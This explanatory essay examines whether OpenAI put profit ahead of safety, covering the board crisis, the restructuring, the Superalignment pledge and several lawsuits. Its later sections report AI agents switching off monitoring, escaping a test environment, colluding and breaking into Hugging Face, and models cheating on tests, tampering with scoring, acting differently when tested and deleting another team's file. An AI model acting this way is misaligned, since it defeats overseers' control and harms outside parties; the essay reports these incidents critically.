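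David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a version of this argument at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was giving an opinion on assumed facts. His reasoning is still sound without those facts, because a false answer about a safety check damages oversight whether or not anyone skips the check.

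It is harder to establish whether the directors thought this way at the time. McCauley and Sutskever made the connection to safety under oath years later, after they had had time to find the best justification for a decision that had gone badly. There is some earlier evidence about Sutskever, whom Marantz and Farrow quote as having said in 2023 that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The remark concerns who should control a dangerous technology, so it fits the second reading much better than the first. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman had doubted him both as a manager and as a leader of a transformative technology.

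The directors most likely acted because they no longer believed Altman, and this probably mattered more to at least Sutskever and McCauley because of what OpenAI was trying to build. By October 2025 Sutskever was less hopeful of finding anyone better. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be "very good with the way of power", and compared the choice to choosing between politicians.

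Neither reading gives much support to the other half of Hinton's explanation, that Altman cared more about profits. Toner and McCauley came closest in a 2024 article for The Economist, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", but they were arguing for outside regulation of AI companies in general. In the testimony that reporters quoted, the directors did not list a preference for profit among their reasons for firing Altman. Someone who wanted to sell GPT-4 Turbo sooner would have had a motive to tell Murati that it could skip the safety board, but Sutskever, who described the episode in his memo, did not know whether Altman had opposed the review.

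## OpenAI's record on safety and profit

OpenAI has clearly become more commercial since 2015, but that alone does not prove Hinton's charge that Altman put profits ahead of safety. A company can pursue revenue and still build its products carefully, and it can neglect safety even if its chief executive has no interest in money. There is strong evidence that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI gave safety less weight than it had promised. The evidence for later years is mixed, and there is little evidence about Altman's own preferences.

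### From a charity to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. The for-profit arm it created in 2019 could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The limit was generous, but the founders thought AGI might be worth far more than any ordinary product, and in that case most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

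In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. Under the plan it published that December, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would own some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but would no longer control the company. Hinton was among many people who campaigned against the plan.

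OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company still abolished the limits on investors' returns when it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital.

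According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, at closing. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it through special voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation can veto the release of new models, one of the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding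 safety and security questions, a stricter rule than the balancing the law usually requires of a public benefit corporation.

The value of these powers depends on who holds them. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, and said the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". But if the Foundation overruled the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on.

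The Foundation also has a bigger financial interest in OpenAI's growth than before. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and wrote that it would be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company". The Foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. When investors' returns were capped, the Foundation stood to gain most after investors had received their maximum return. Now it gains whenever the share price rises, and it loses money if it holds back a profitable product.

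### The argument from capital

OpenAI defends these changes by arguing that a charity cannot raise enough money to build AGI. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In May 2025 Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available and might eventually need trillions. OpenAI had said in its December 2024 plan that investors on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required.

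The claim about cost is hard to dispute. But the mission requires OpenAI to spend so much only if AGI will be safer with OpenAI among the first to build it. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger has no reason to accept that.

The need to raise capital also fails to justify OpenAI's original plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI kept that control, at least formally, and its investors stayed. By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to go public, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

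Although OpenAI had become more commercial, it was losing billions of dollars a year when Hinton spoke of "profits". His charge makes sense only if he meant revenue, growth and the prospect of later profits, which is probably how most people understood him.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best evidence for Hinton's view concerns computing power, which AI researchers need for nearly all their experiments. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who had previously worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

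OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of computing power, equal to a fifth of what it had in mid-2023. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips, so even if the company kept its pledge, the team would be getting much less than 20% by 2027. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the computing power over the four years.

Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. In 2025, Hinton recalled that OpenAI had promised safety a significant share and then cut it. His account was roughly right, although OpenAI seems never to have provided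 the full amount.

Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever and, unlike Sutskever, explained why. He wrote on 17 May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

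Leike's complaint is very close to what Hinton said five months later, and Leike knew the facts first-hand. It calls for some caution, because the head of any research team is likely to think the team needs more resources, and because Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. But he was complaining about a specific public promise, and Altman did not contradict him.

Few other departing employees were as open, but that is weak evidence of what they thought, because until that month OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it.

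### Safety rules, tests and staff

OpenAI still does a good deal of safety work. In December 2023 it published the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. If a model reaches the "high" level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it, and if it reaches the "critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish and follow such rules.

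When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and make sure that relaxing the requirements did not add much to the overall danger.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the new California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

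OpenAI also publishes safety tests of its models. In September 2026 it reported that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about half as often as by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test and chose the comparison, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

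OpenAI was also extending its monitoring of models for such behaviour, but in October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.) The disclosure suggests that OpenAI cared about more than its image.

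Staffing is harder to judge. After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and moved their members to other work. It also hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. Safety work can continue after a team closes, and researchers may have more influence if they sit beside the people building the models, though they may also find it harder to object. There seems to be no public count of how many people at OpenAI now work on safety, or of how much computing power they get, so outsiders can't tell whether their share has recovered since 2024.

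### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

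Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The three researchers investigated why the agents attacked, but did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about whether commercial haste had left the test environment insecure.

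California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

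The office that had negotiated OpenAI's safety commitments a year earlier was making the same charge as Hinton, but against the whole company. No court has yet tested it. Researchers can also have a good reason to remove safeguards during a test, since they must see what a model can do without them to know how dangerous it is. OpenAI's failure was in containing and watching the agents. Haste could explain that, but so could incompetence or surprise at what the agents managed to do together.

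OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. He told Boone that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

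Pusateri is right that rivals have the same problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Stokel-Walker described another British evaluation in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions online. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

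So an incident at OpenAI is poor evidence that Altman's priorities caused it. But the comparison does not rule out commercial pressure as a cause, because OpenAI's rivals compete for the same customers and investors. If all these companies are moving too fast, they could all have accidents for the same reason.

### How often the models cheat

Released models can be compared more directly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages results from 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish a job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

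OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI did not design this test, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so developers cannot train models on them. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI has simply stopped caring about safety, especially as the July agents were also trying to cheat.

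But it does not show that OpenAI puts safety before profit. Customers will pay more for an agent that does what they ask, so a company interested only in revenue would also want to stop its models from cheating. The Superalignment pledge is a better test of priorities, because OpenAI could not use the computing power it gave to long-term research for products. The tracker also measures how finished models behave, while the California case is about how OpenAI handles experimental ones.

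### Altman's financial interest

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, was paid enough for health insurance and did the job because he loved it. OpenAI's tax filing put his pay that year at about $76,000. He did have a small indirect interest, through a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. In September 2024, shortly before Hinton's remark, news reports said the board was discussing giving him a stake. Altman told staff there were no plans for a giant one. He received no shares in the 2025 restructuring.

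Altman's co-founders did far better financially. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, more than four times Sutskever's. Even 1% of OpenAI would have been worth more than $8 billion by then. If Altman had cared mainly about getting rich from OpenAI, he would surely have asked for shares early on.

Altman can gain from OpenAI's decisions in other ways, however. He was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay for Reddit's content, and he has invested heavily in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up he had also invested in. OpenAI has said that it manages such conflicts and that its independent directors approved the Reddit deal. These interests are a reason to supervise Altman closely, but they don't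 show that he released a model too early or denied a safety team the resources it needed.

Altman's lack of shares also does not show that he puts safety first. He might want OpenAI to grow to gain influence or beat Google, or he might believe that the mission depends on revenue. An outsider can hardly tell these motives apart, because they would lead a chief executive to approve most of the same products and funding rounds.

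Safety and profit would conflict when safety research needed something that the business also wanted, as the Superalignment team did. Altman was in charge, so he bears responsibility for the unkept promise, but the public evidence does not show who refused the team's requests or what he said about them. His support for the December 2024 plan is also suggestive, because the plan would have weakened the body that had fired him a year earlier. That gives him a possible motive unrelated to profit.

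One state, Florida, has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI, in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general as saying that they "have chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids". The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not the control of AGI. California's suit names OpenAI's Foundation and company, along with 100 unidentified parties, but does not name Altman.

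### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit might have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it.

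On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing.

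OpenAI therefore won without a finding that it had kept faith with its mission. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). There seems to be no reliable report that he has filed the appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle to win because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. The appeal would be about the deadline, so even if he won, another court would probably still have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.
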